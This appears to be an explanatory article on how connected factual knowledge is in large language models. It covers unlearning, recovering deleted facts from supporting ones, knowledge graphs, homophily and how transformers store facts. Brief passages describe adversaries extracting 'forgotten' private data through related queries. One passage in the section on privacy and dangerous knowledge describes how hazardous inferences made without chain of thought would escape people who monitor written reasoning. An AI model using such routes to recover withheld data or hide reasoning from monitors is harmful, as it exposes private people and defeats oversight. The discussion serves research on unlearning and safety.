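# How connected factual knowledge is in large language models, and whether missing facts can be inferred from related ones

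## What it means for one fact to be inferable from others

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. Training on books, web pages and other writing adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, and teaches it many facts about the world. Some of those facts together imply others, so researchers ask how connected a model's facts are, and whether a person, or the model itself, can infer a missing fact from the ones that remain.

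Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate the problem with Ron and Ginny Weasley, a brother and sister in the Harry Potter novels. Suppose engineers alter a model so that it no longer reveals that the two are siblings, a procedure called unlearning. If a user asks whether Ron and Ginny are siblings, the model answers "I don't know." If the user asks who Ron's parents are, and then who Ginny's are, it answers Arthur and Molly Weasley both times. Anyone who understands the word "sibling" can infer the deleted fact from those two answers. Here the sibling relation is the target fact, the one that has been deleted, withheld or never stated, and the facts about the parents are its supporting facts.

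### How a model comes to hold facts

A model learns such facts from text during training. As it processes a passage about Ron and his father Arthur, it predicts each next word in turn, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct word slightly more probable next time. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) describe how each encounter with a fact makes the model slightly more likely to complete it correctly, though some of this gain fades as training moves on to other text.

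Researchers have to ask a model questions to find out which facts it holds, because there is no list to read. They therefore need a definition of holding a fact that they can check against the model's answers. *Breaking Chains* (2024) uses a common one, in which a model holds a fact if it produces the right object when given the subject and the relation. For example, a model that can answer "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" holds that fact. The test is a little crude, since a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another.

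A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Arthur, father of, Ron). Longer statements can be split into several triples, which can then share entities with triples from elsewhere. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) does this with the sentence that Leonard Nimoy was an actor who played Spock in the film Star Trek. Drawing every entity as a point and every relation as a labelled link produces a knowledge graph. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) that the definition remains contentious, but this core of it is generally agreed. They also explain the "open world assumption", under which a link missing from the graph is unknown rather than false. The sibling fact is likewise unknown to a model that has lost it, but a model that firmly answers "no" when asked about it contradicts its own facts about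 the parents.

In the Weasley graph, a path runs from Ron to Arthur to Ginny. It is a supporting path because it gives grounds for inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Many paths are not supporting. For example, Ron is a friend of Harry Potter and Harry marries Ginny, which also links Ron to Ginny but gives no reason to think they are siblings. Wang and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and check whether each path they find supports the target.

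Triples suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. Hogan and colleagues observe that a statement such as "all capitals are cities", which covers indefinitely many entities, needs a rule. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biographical attributes, which are easy to represent as single facts, with medicine and law, where one piece of knowledge depends on many others. Most research on inferable facts uses people, places and family trees, where triples work well.

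A model's parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in its weights. The prompt, the text a user supplies with a question, is a separate source, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) distinguishes the two by making them conflict. The prompt contains the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by a question about Paris. If the model answers "Italy", it has relied on the prompt, and if it answers "France", it has relied on its weights.

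The same distinction matters for inference, because a model can simply read both parent facts if a user pastes them into the prompt, but otherwise must recall them first. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) place invented facts sometimes in the weights and sometimes in the prompt. One such fact is that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when it cools below −10 °C. Their questions include whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. A model could recite the fact about melting and still answer the vessel question incorrectly, so they grade using a fact separately from reciting it.

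### Entailment and statistical inference

The parent facts do not yield the sibling fact unaided. It also takes a rule: if two different people have the same parents, they are siblings. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, build their definition on rules of this kind. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model holds and $R$ a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and to which the rules can add nothing new. To construct it, one applies every rule to every combination of facts that fits, adds the conclusions to the set, and repeats until no new conclusion appears. A target fact $k$ is then inferable from the others if

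$$k \in \Omega(K \setminus \{k\}, R).$$

In the Weasley example, applying one rule once is enough to infer that Ron and Ginny are full siblings. The rule has to require that they share both parents, because if they shared only Arthur, they would be half-siblings.

This is entailment, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Much everyday inference is statistical, a weaker kind in which the premises only raise the probability of the conclusion. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, imagine a woman, Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes her books in French. The text never states her native language. A reader would assume that it is French and would probably be right. Each further detail about her makes an exception less likely but doesn't rule it out. In an example from Hogan and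 colleagues, 187 of 195 capitals have an international airport, so one can predict with a confidence of about 0.96 that a given capital has one. That prediction would be wrong for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein.

The border between the two kinds is less tidy than the definitions suggest, because most rules about the real world have exceptions. In the leading example from Wu and colleagues' paper, Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, so Wyatt is Camila's child. That follows from the rule they adopt, but in reality Wyatt might be Xavier's son by someone else. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites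 also form craters. Inferability therefore usually comes in degrees. The practical argument still holds, because someone who recovers a private fact with 95% confidence has most of what they wanted.

Wei and colleagues define inferability as a matter of degree. Their definition uses a judge, a function that scores how strongly a set of facts supports a target fact. For example, someone who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions may well be its CEO, and each clue adds some support. The score also depends on the judge, because a judge with more knowledge of companies can infer more from the same clues.

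The supporting facts can be uncertain too. Wang and colleagues give every fact a confidence and assign a path the confidence of its least certain fact, reasoning that the conclusion needs all of them. This score can overstate the probability that all the facts hold. If a model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 80% to his being Ginny's, the path scores 0.8. The probability that both facts hold is between 0.7 and 0.8, and it is 0.72 if the two errors are independent.

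### Five claims about connected knowledge

When researchers write that a model's knowledge is "connected" or "interdependent", they may mean any of five things.

1. The facts a model holds jointly imply other facts.
2. An outside reasoner, human or machine, can get the model to state those facts and can then draw the conclusion.
3. The model can draw the conclusion by chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that it writes out before it answers.
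4. The model can draw the conclusion by latent composition, joining the stored facts inside the network without writing any intermediate step.
5. Training a model on one fact, or changing or deleting one, alters its answers about others.

The facts in a printed encyclopedia imply other facts, which a reader can infer by looking up the relevant entries. This is true even though the book itself cannot reason and tearing out one page leaves the others unchanged.

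The altered Weasley model can fall between the encyclopedia and a competent reasoner. When asked for a one-word answer on whether Ginny is Ron's sister, it may say "no", although the facts it holds imply that she is. Someone else could work out the right answer by asking it two questions about parents. If the model can write before it answers, it may first write that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both, and then answer correctly. Otherwise, it has to get from Ron to his parents and from them to Ginny within the fixed number of layers that the network runs through before it produces a word, which it may not manage. Writing helps because each written word becomes new input, so the network can start again from "Arthur" as if the user had mentioned him.

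Arthur is a bridge entity here, the unnamed entity that joins two facts. Bridge entities are easiest to see in two-hop questions, which require joining two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono, but the prompt never names Lennon. For latent composition, the network has to represent the bridge entity internally and then use what it has stored about that entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looks for these two steps with prompts such as one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

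A correct answer does not prove that the network took both steps. If the training text often mentioned "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, the model may have learned the pairing directly as a shortcut. The Weasleys make a poor test for the same reason, since many web pages call Ginny Ron's sister and the two share a surname. Models can also be right about each single fact but wrong about the question that joins them, a failure known as the "compositionality gap" (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026). *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that latent composition can extend chain of thought. If a model joins two facts inside the network for each step it writes, ten written steps could in principle cover twenty hops, compared with ten for a model that manages only one hop at a time.

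### Does a model store each fact separately?

Whether changing one fact alters a model's answers about others depends on how the model stores facts. The simplest hypothesis, atomic storage, is that a model stores each fact separately, so that removing or changing one does not affect the rest.

Some evidence fits the view that a language model stores facts separately. Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one fact, works fact by fact. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reports that it scales to thousands of edits. The paper also notes that the knowledge in a model's weights can be directional, so a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A". Such a model might name Arthur as Ron's father but leave Ron out of a list of Arthur's children, which is roughly what one would expect if it had stored a sentence without linking the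 two people.

In *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) study a design that comes close to literal atomic storage. Some recent models have a large lookup table beside their ordinary weights, and the words in the input determine which rows the model reads. Engineers can write a fact into a few rows without changing the answers to unrelated prompts, and can later undo the edit exactly by restoring the old rows. But a language model's ordinary weights lack the addresses that this table has by design.

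The main rival view is entanglement. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a network as spreading each fact over representations it also uses for other facts, so that changing one fact can disturb unrelated ones. Mehri and Schütze investigate a more orderly kind of sharing. They hypothesize that for some relations one simple (linear) formula can read the answer off the network's internal representation of any subject, so that the same formula gives the continent of Paris, Munich and Tokyo. They expect such facts to be "active", meaning that they support new learning. For example, a model that learns something new about Paris and other European places would extend it to Munich. A model can recall "inert" facts but cannot build on them. On this view, how facts are stored may differ from one relation to the next.

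Another possibility is that the links in a network follow inference, so that changing one fact affects the facts that imply it or follow from it. Deleting the sibling fact would have a different effect under each view. Under atomic storage, nothing else would change. Under entanglement, some unrelated answers would get worse, perhaps about the rivers of France. If sibling facts share a format, the model may become unsure about other siblings, such as Fred and George Weasley. If the links follow inference, it should become less sure who Ron's and Ginny's parents are.

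Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both object that unlearning methods treat facts as isolated targets, while knowledge in language models is highly interconnected. They are right that the deleted fact leaks, but the leak requires only that other facts imply the deleted one, which depends on their content and not on interconnected storage. The leak arises most easily if each fact is stored separately, because the deletion then leaves all the facts that imply the deleted one intact.

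### Privacy, corrections and dangerous knowledge

Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR can require a company to remove a person's data. Suppose a company makes its model forget who Camila Flores's child is. An adversary can still infer the answer by extracting her husband's name and his son's name from the model. Camila's data is exposed whether or not the model can make this inference itself, because an outsider can. This is the reason for distinguishing superficial unlearning, which removes only the target fact, from deep unlearning, after which nobody can infer the target from what remains.

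When developers correct a fact in a model, they want the change to spread to related facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is updated with the name of a new president. It may name the new president correctly but fail to name the president's spouse, even though it has stored whom that person married. Atomic storage would not by itself cause this failure, because a model that answered by going from the new president to the marriage would be right without a change to any other fact. But if the model had stored the old spouse's name as a separate fact, it would go on repeating it.

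*Connecting the Dots* (2024) considers a case in which developers remove every explicit statement of a hazardous fact, such as one about synthesising a pathogen, from a model's training text. Indirect evidence for the fact may remain, scattered across many documents that describe standard laboratory protocols. An expert who already has most of this evidence might need only one or two pieces from the model, but a layperson would need the model to put the pieces together. That would require out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in the model's training data but not in the prompt. If the model could do this without chain of thought, people who monitor its written reasoning would not see the inference.

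## Surveys of what models know, mapped onto knowledge graphs

The facts a model appears to know depend heavily on how researchers ask. An early method was the fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as "The capital of France is ___". Petroni and colleagues popularized it in 2019 with LAMA, a set of these prompts based on existing triples and question sets. They proposed that a language model could serve as a knowledge base. Researchers also use open questions ("What is the capital of France?") and multiple-choice questions, or ask the model whether a statement is true.

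A model has to produce the answer when it fills in a blank or responds to an open question, but it only has to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice or true/false question, where guessing also helps more. A model that answers "true" to everything gets a perfect score if all the statements are true. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which a model has to accept Paris as the capital of France and also reject Berlin. Random guessing then succeeds a quarter of the time, the same as on a multiple-choice question with four options.

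All of these methods miss facts that nobody thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead ask a model for everything it knows about a subject. They tested 20 models on 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects and compared the answers with about 110 facts per subject, extracted from Wikipedia and the web. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most reference facts, at 34.9%. GPT-5 Nano was the most cautious. The reference texts supported 92.8% of its statements, but it covered only 8.9% of the reference facts.

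### When a fact counts as known

Low coverage doesn't show that a model lacks the facts. In the same study, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2% of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 30.6% at its highest. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which describes a tool for extracting a model's facts on any topic, treats the extracted facts as a lower bound on what the model holds. Extraction can also overstate what a model knows. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "U-Bahn Dresden", GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

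In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using several formats for each fact. Models answered each question eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. To test whether a model "encodes" a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about it. To test whether it "knows" the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject, and the model had to pass all four.

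GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough for a fact to count as encoded and one failure is enough for it not to count as known. The direction of the question also matters. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when asked in the original direction (for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig) and 74% in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk club). With multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 tests.

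Which standard to use depends on the purpose. Someone trying to infer a deleted fact can ask in every format and needs each supporting fact to surface only once, so the lenient standard is the relevant one. A model that relies on latent composition gets no such second chances. (Whether it stores a fact separately for each format is a question about its internal encoding.)

### Knowledge homophily

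After scoring a model on many facts, researchers can mark the scores on a knowledge graph to see where the known facts lie. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* and extended it in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025). They hypothesized that a model's knowledge shows homophily, the tendency of connected things to be alike, so that a model that knows a lot about one entity also knows a lot about its neighbours in the graph.

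They turned each triple into a sentence and asked the model whether it was true or false, scoring 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". (Some tests of unlearning keep the model's confidence as well.) The knowledgeability of an entity $v$ is its average score over $T(v)$, the set of triples in which it appears as subject or object:

$$K(v) = \frac{1}{|T(v)|} \sum_{t \in T(v)} K(t).$$

If the model accepts eight of the ten facts about an entity, then $K(v) = 0.8$. The homophily of $v$ compares this with the scores of its neighbours $N(v)$:

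$$H(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} |K(v) - K(u)|.$$

Suppose an entity with a score of 0.8 has three neighbours with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which average about 0.17, so the entity's homophily is about 0.83.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. For each of five knowledge graphs, Sahu and colleagues used a large connected part:

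| Graph | Subject matter | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | Facts from Wikipedia abstracts | 46,891 | 193,781 |
| WD50K | General facts from Wikidata | 5,140 | 34,208 |
| CoDEx-S | General facts, many about occupations | 2,034 | 36,543 |
| PharmKG8K | Genes, drugs and diseases | 6,877 | 98,537 |
| MVPKG | US legislation, elections and diplomacy | 9,055 | 255,697 |

In all five graphs, the homophily of individual entities peaks at around 0.8. In one part of T-Rex, for example, scores are uniform within each of two clusters, high for countries and lower for historical football players and events. The average homophily of a whole graph is mostly above 0.74. Sahu and colleagues chose this benchmark because it is the homophily of Citeseer, a network of scientific papers that is a standard example of high homophily.

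That comparison is weaker than it looks, because chance alone would produce a much higher score for knowledgeability than for Citeseer. Citeseer's figure is the share of citations that join two papers on the same topic. There are six topics, so citations placed at random would score just under 0.2. For knowledgeability, two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so entities with nothing in common would score about 0.67.

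Sahu and colleagues also compared each entity with randomly chosen entities in place of its neighbours, which is a better test. Real neighbours were more alike in every graph, and the difference was statistically significant. But this baseline is also flawed, because the fact that links two neighbours counts towards both of their scores. In a ring-shaped graph, for example, each entity has just two facts, one linking it to the neighbour on each side. If a model answers by tossing a coin, the scores of two neighbours can differ only through the two facts they don't share, and the average difference is 0.25. For two entities that are not neighbours, it is 0.375. Random answers therefore give a homophily of 0.75 against a random baseline of 0.625, and 0.75 is higher than the homophily of Citeseer.

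This distortion shrinks as entities have more facts. The five graphs average between about 8 and about 36 facts per entity, so the distortion probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Leaving the linking fact out of both scores would be an easy way to check. Another problem is that every statement in the test is true. If a model tends to agree with statements about countries and reject statements about genes, because countries sound more familiar, its scores will show homophily whatever it knows.

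An experiment in the earlier paper gives some idea of how much an entity's neighbours help in predicting its knowledgeability. Sahu and colleagues trained small networks to make this prediction for entities they had not seen. One network received only an arbitrary code for each entity, which carries no information about a new one, and its predictions were off by 0.16 to 0.30 on average. Networks that could also use the graph reduced the error modestly, by 0.02 to 0.07.

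It is still enough to be useful, though. Engineers who teach a model new facts by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples, want to skip facts it already knows, but testing every fact takes a lot of computation. Sahu and colleagues tested a sample, used the graph to predict the scores of the remaining entities, and selected facts about those with the lowest predicted scores. On average, 61.2% of the selected facts were new to the model, compared with 54.4% under random selection. Fine-tuning on the selected facts raised the share of a held-out set of facts that the models accepted from 49.9% to 67.7%, compared with 60.5% under random selection.

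The held-out facts concerned entities that did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the gain could mean that new facts support others. The models may also have simply learned to answer "true" more often, which would raise the score on a test with no false statements.

The second application was retrieval, in which a program looks up facts in a graph and adds them to the prompt. Sahu and colleagues favoured entities that the model probably knew little about, which raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 30.9% to 34.2% on T-Rex and from 21.4% to 22.2% on PharmKG8K.

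### Known together, or supporting each other?

Training texts could produce homophily even if neighbouring facts don't support each other inside the model. An article about France also names Paris, the French president and the neighbouring countries, so a model trained on many such articles has many chances to learn about all of them. It has few chances to learn about an obscure footballer or his club, which few articles mention.

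Sahu and colleagues found that knowledgeability rises with the number of links an entity has, and that entities in tightly knit groups also score higher. They suggest that entities with many links probably appear more often in training text, and that texts mention an entity in a tightly knit group whenever the group comes up.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *LMEnt*. They trained small models on English Wikipedia after labelling where each entity occurs, including places where the text refers to it only as "the team" or "she", so they could count how often a question's subject and answer appeared in the same passage. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure entities, their models answered 7.4% correctly overall, but 66% when subject and answer often appeared together. Four other small models showed a similar gap. Pairs that often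 appear together also tend to be famous, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a passage. Still, it shows that exposure in training text can produce large differences in what a model knows, even without inference.

Homophily is compatible with atomic storage. A printed encyclopedia with thorough articles on geography and almost none on football would score high on homophily, although none of its entries depends on another. Homophily also doesn't depend on what the facts are about. Paris is the capital of France and hosted the 1900 Olympics, and both facts are well known, but neither gives a reason to believe the other. To show that one fact supports another, one would have to change or remove one fact and see whether the model's answers about its neighbours change.

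An outside reasoner may be able to infer a deleted fact if the model still knows related ones. A model that knew a fact well before someone deleted it probably also knows a lot about the entities involved, and some of that may imply the deleted fact. Sahu and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit homophily in a similar way, by asking about groups of related entities.

### Models that contradict what their answers imply

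If stored facts supported each other, a model's answers should at least agree with what its other answers imply. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) measured this agreement in *BeliefBank*. They wrote 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a bird, then X has wings", and applied them to 85 animals and plants. A constraint is applicable if the model accepts its "if" part, and violated if the model then rejects the conclusion. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the model does not violate.

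In their leading example, a model answers that a swallow is not a fish, but also that it has gills. When they add its earlier answer, "a swallow is not a fish", to the prompt, it correctly answers that a swallow has no gills. So the model used the fact when it was in the prompt, but not when it was only in its weights. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment with a more direct contradiction, in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

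A high consistency score would not prove that a model makes inferences, because the model may have learned "swallows are birds" and "swallows have wings" from separate sentences. A low score is more informative, since it means the model accepted premises without reaching the conclusions.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, looked for such failures on a much larger scale in GPTKB v1.5, a collection of 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. Its makers had asked the model for facts about one subject, then about the entities named in its answers, and so on. About 75% of a sample of the triples were true. If A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, but only 16% of the spouse triples and 23% of the sibling triples appeared in both directions.

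The missing reverse statements might only have shown that the collection was incomplete, so Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of the spouse statements and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse. It gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time, and a wrong name in the remaining cases. They conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", which goes too far because the test asked only for names. A model may accept that marriage is mutual but still fail to name a little-known wife's famous husband. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recognise reverse answers they cannot produce. A reasoner outside the model doesn't have this difficulty, because it can derive the reverse from one statement and the rule that marriage is mutual.

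### Storing millions of facts and inferring new ones

These surveys cover finished models, whose training text is mostly unknown. In *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more control over what their models had learned. They further trained four existing models, two versions of T5 and two of LLaMA-2, on 46 million triples from Wikidata. The models learned to supply the object of each triple given its subject and relation. They were then tested on recall, flexibility and inference.

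He and colleagues graded answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. On a sample of the training triples, LLaMA-2-13b scored 81.64% and T5-large 63.07%. All the models did worse on rare entities and relations. To test how flexibly the models could use what they had stored, the researchers fine-tuned them on some of the PopQA questions and asked them the rest. The models did considerably better than versions that had never trained on the triples, and they answered better the more triples they had stored, so they could retrieve in ordinary language what they had learned as triples.

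Inference did not improve in the same way. One test used 350 true facts that were missing from Wikidata. Training on the triples helped somewhat, but the models did not keep improving as they memorised more, and the larger LLaMA-2 models did worse than T5. A second test reversed 1,050 stored facts whose reverse was not in the training triples. The models barely improved on these reversed facts, even as they recalled more of the original ones.

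The models did better at joining two facts. He and colleagues wrote eight rules that combine two relations into a third, and chose 1,200 cases in which the training triples contained both premises but not the conclusion. In their opening example, the premises are that Peter Handke wrote *The Goalie's Anxiety at the Penalty Kick* and that he speaks German, and the conclusion is that the book is in German. This conclusion is probable but not certain, since authors sometimes write in a second language. Training on the triples helped the models reach such conclusions, but after a certain point, better recall of the premises brought no further gain.

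The models had to answer immediately, without chain of thought, so the test measures latent composition. Some correct answers may come from shortcuts, since T5 and LLaMA-2 had already been trained on large amounts of web text, which may well have stated the language of Handke's novel directly.

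## How facts are encoded inside the network

Researchers often cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it combined stored facts or used a shortcut. So they also examine the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see what happens.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, which it learned in training. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers that update them. A token's vector at any point in the stack is its hidden state.

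Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", it can bring information about Davis to the word "the", where the model has to predict what comes next. Attention has several heads, and each can move different information. The feed-forward block works on each token separately and adds its output to the token's hidden state.

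### Knowledge neurons

Early work looked for facts in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron in these blocks has two vectors, a key and a value. If the incoming hidden state matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the output. For example, a neuron whose key matches "the capital of Ireland" could add a value that makes "Dublin" more likely. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces this idea to Geva and colleagues, who found in 2021 that keys respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a".

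Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that had a large effect for most of them. They searched 36,864 neurons in BERT, an early transformer, and found about four per fact. Switching these off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%.

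The average of four neurons per fact largely reflects the selection threshold, which the researchers adjusted until the average lay between two and five. A 29% drop also leaves most of an answer's probability intact. For example, a probability of 80% would fall to about 57%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

Meng and colleagues proposed a fuller account in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). On their hypothesis, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recognise a subject at its last token and add what the model has memorised about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. To test the hypothesis, they changed the weights $W$ of a single block so that the key for a subject, $k_*$, produced a new value, $v_*$:

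$$\hat{W} k_* = v_*.$$

The researchers chose the change that interfered least with the block's other memories. A successful edit shows only that engineers can write a fact into one place. The model may have stored the original fact elsewhere or in several places.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a language model stores a single fact in several places. In the paper's illustration, a set of four neurons and a set of two can each express the fact that Delta was the dominant variant of COVID-19. The set of four also stores the capital of China, and the set of two also stores the capital of the United States. To find such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, the researchers grouped neurons by the strength of their connections and kept each group that could express a fact on its own. They then switched the groups off one after another. The probability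 of the right answer fell by less than 20% while at least one group was still on, and by roughly 40% to 60% once all of them were off.

This is hard to reconcile with atomic storage. Removing one set of neurons leaves the fact in place, and removing every set may damage facts about capitals. But the shared neurons do not connect the facts logically, since nothing about COVID-19 follows from the capital of China.

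### Reading an object off its subject

Hidden states offer another way to study storage. As a model processes the name "Miles Davis", its layers fill the hidden state at "Davis" with attributes, such as his instrument and his birthplace. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula per relation can read these attributes out. The formula is

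$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = W_r s + b_r,$$

where $s$ is the subject's hidden state. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ depend on the relation $r$ but not on the subject, so the formula for "plays the instrument" should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this decoder "surprisingly simple", since it stands in for many layers of more complicated computation.

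Hernandez and colleagues derived each formula from only eight examples, by measuring how small changes in the subject's hidden state affected the model's output. They tested 47 relations on the model GPT-J, using only facts it answered correctly. For almost half of the relations, the formula agreed with the model on more than 60% of subjects. GPT-J could also name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear formula agreed with its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them this way.

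The formula also works in reverse. The researchers calculated what change to Davis's hidden state should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change and checked the model's answer. For selected relations, this succeeded about as often as replacing Davis's hidden state with Cat Stevens's. The model therefore uses the information that the formula extracts.

A linear formula can even reveal a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-J with prompts that gave a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied the formula to the hidden state of the subject, the formula's top answer was correct 54% of the time.

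Why some relations are easier to read than others is less clear. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) presents evidence that the cause lies in how the model represents the subject. A measure that uses neither the wording of the relation nor any of its objects still has a correlation of 0.74, across 28 relations, with how well the formulas work. (Whether readable facts also support new learning, as Mehri and Schütze expect, is a question for fine-tuning experiments.)

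Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a model might store facts this way because it saves space. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's embedding became a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, and the feed-forward block learned to pick out the requested attribute. With 16 relations, embeddings of 128 numbers were enough. When the embeddings were fixed at their random starting values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the models needed embeddings of 512 numbers.

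Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the feed-forward block and wrote new facts into the embeddings. Without further training, the model answered correctly on a substantial share of them. So in these small models, the feed-forward block works as a selector rather than storing the facts, contrary to the knowledge-neuron account. Consistent with this, when the embeddings were too small, about 80% of wrong answers gave another attribute of the right subject, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace.

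The same theory indicates roughly how much model capacity latent composition requires. Suppose every subject has $R$ relations and a question has $k$ hops. If a model stores its facts in the embeddings and must answer without writing out intermediate steps, the embedding size must grow roughly with $R^k$, because each embedding has to contain the answers to all possible chains of questions. With chain of thought, the size grows only with $R$, because the model can look up each intermediate entity in turn. For ten relations and three hops, the factors are 1,000 without chain of thought and 10 with it. A model can avoid the large embeddings by using one layer per hop, but each layer then needs a feed-forward block big enough to hold every fact.

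Linear encoding groups the facts about one subject but doesn't connect them logically. Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts, so none implied any other, and the models still encoded them linearly.

### Lookup tables and maps

Inferring a missing fact requires connections between entities, including entities that never appear together in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a network can form such connections while memorising individual facts.

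For example, a small railway might have two lines that start at a station called Hub. One runs through Ash and Elm to Oak, and the other through Bay and Cove to Dune. The training text covers only which stations are neighbours, so Oak and Ash never appear together in it.

A model could memorise the railway as a lookup table, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory. Every station $u$ has an arbitrary embedding $\Phi(u)$, which works like a serial number and gives no hint of where the station is. A separate matrix $W$ records the pairs of neighbours, and the model scores a pair of stations by

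$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W\, \Phi(v).$$

The score is high if $u$ and $v$ are neighbours and close to zero for all other pairs. Oak and Ash get the same score as Oak and Bay, although only Oak and Ash are on the same line.

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves form a map, and the model needs no matrix:

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v).$$

The simplest map of the railway has one number per station: 0.97 for Oak, 0.78 for Elm, 0.43 for Ash, 0 for Hub, −0.43 for Bay, −0.78 for Cove and −0.97 for Dune. A pair's score is the product of its two numbers, so it is 0.42 for Oak and Ash and −0.42 for Oak and Bay.

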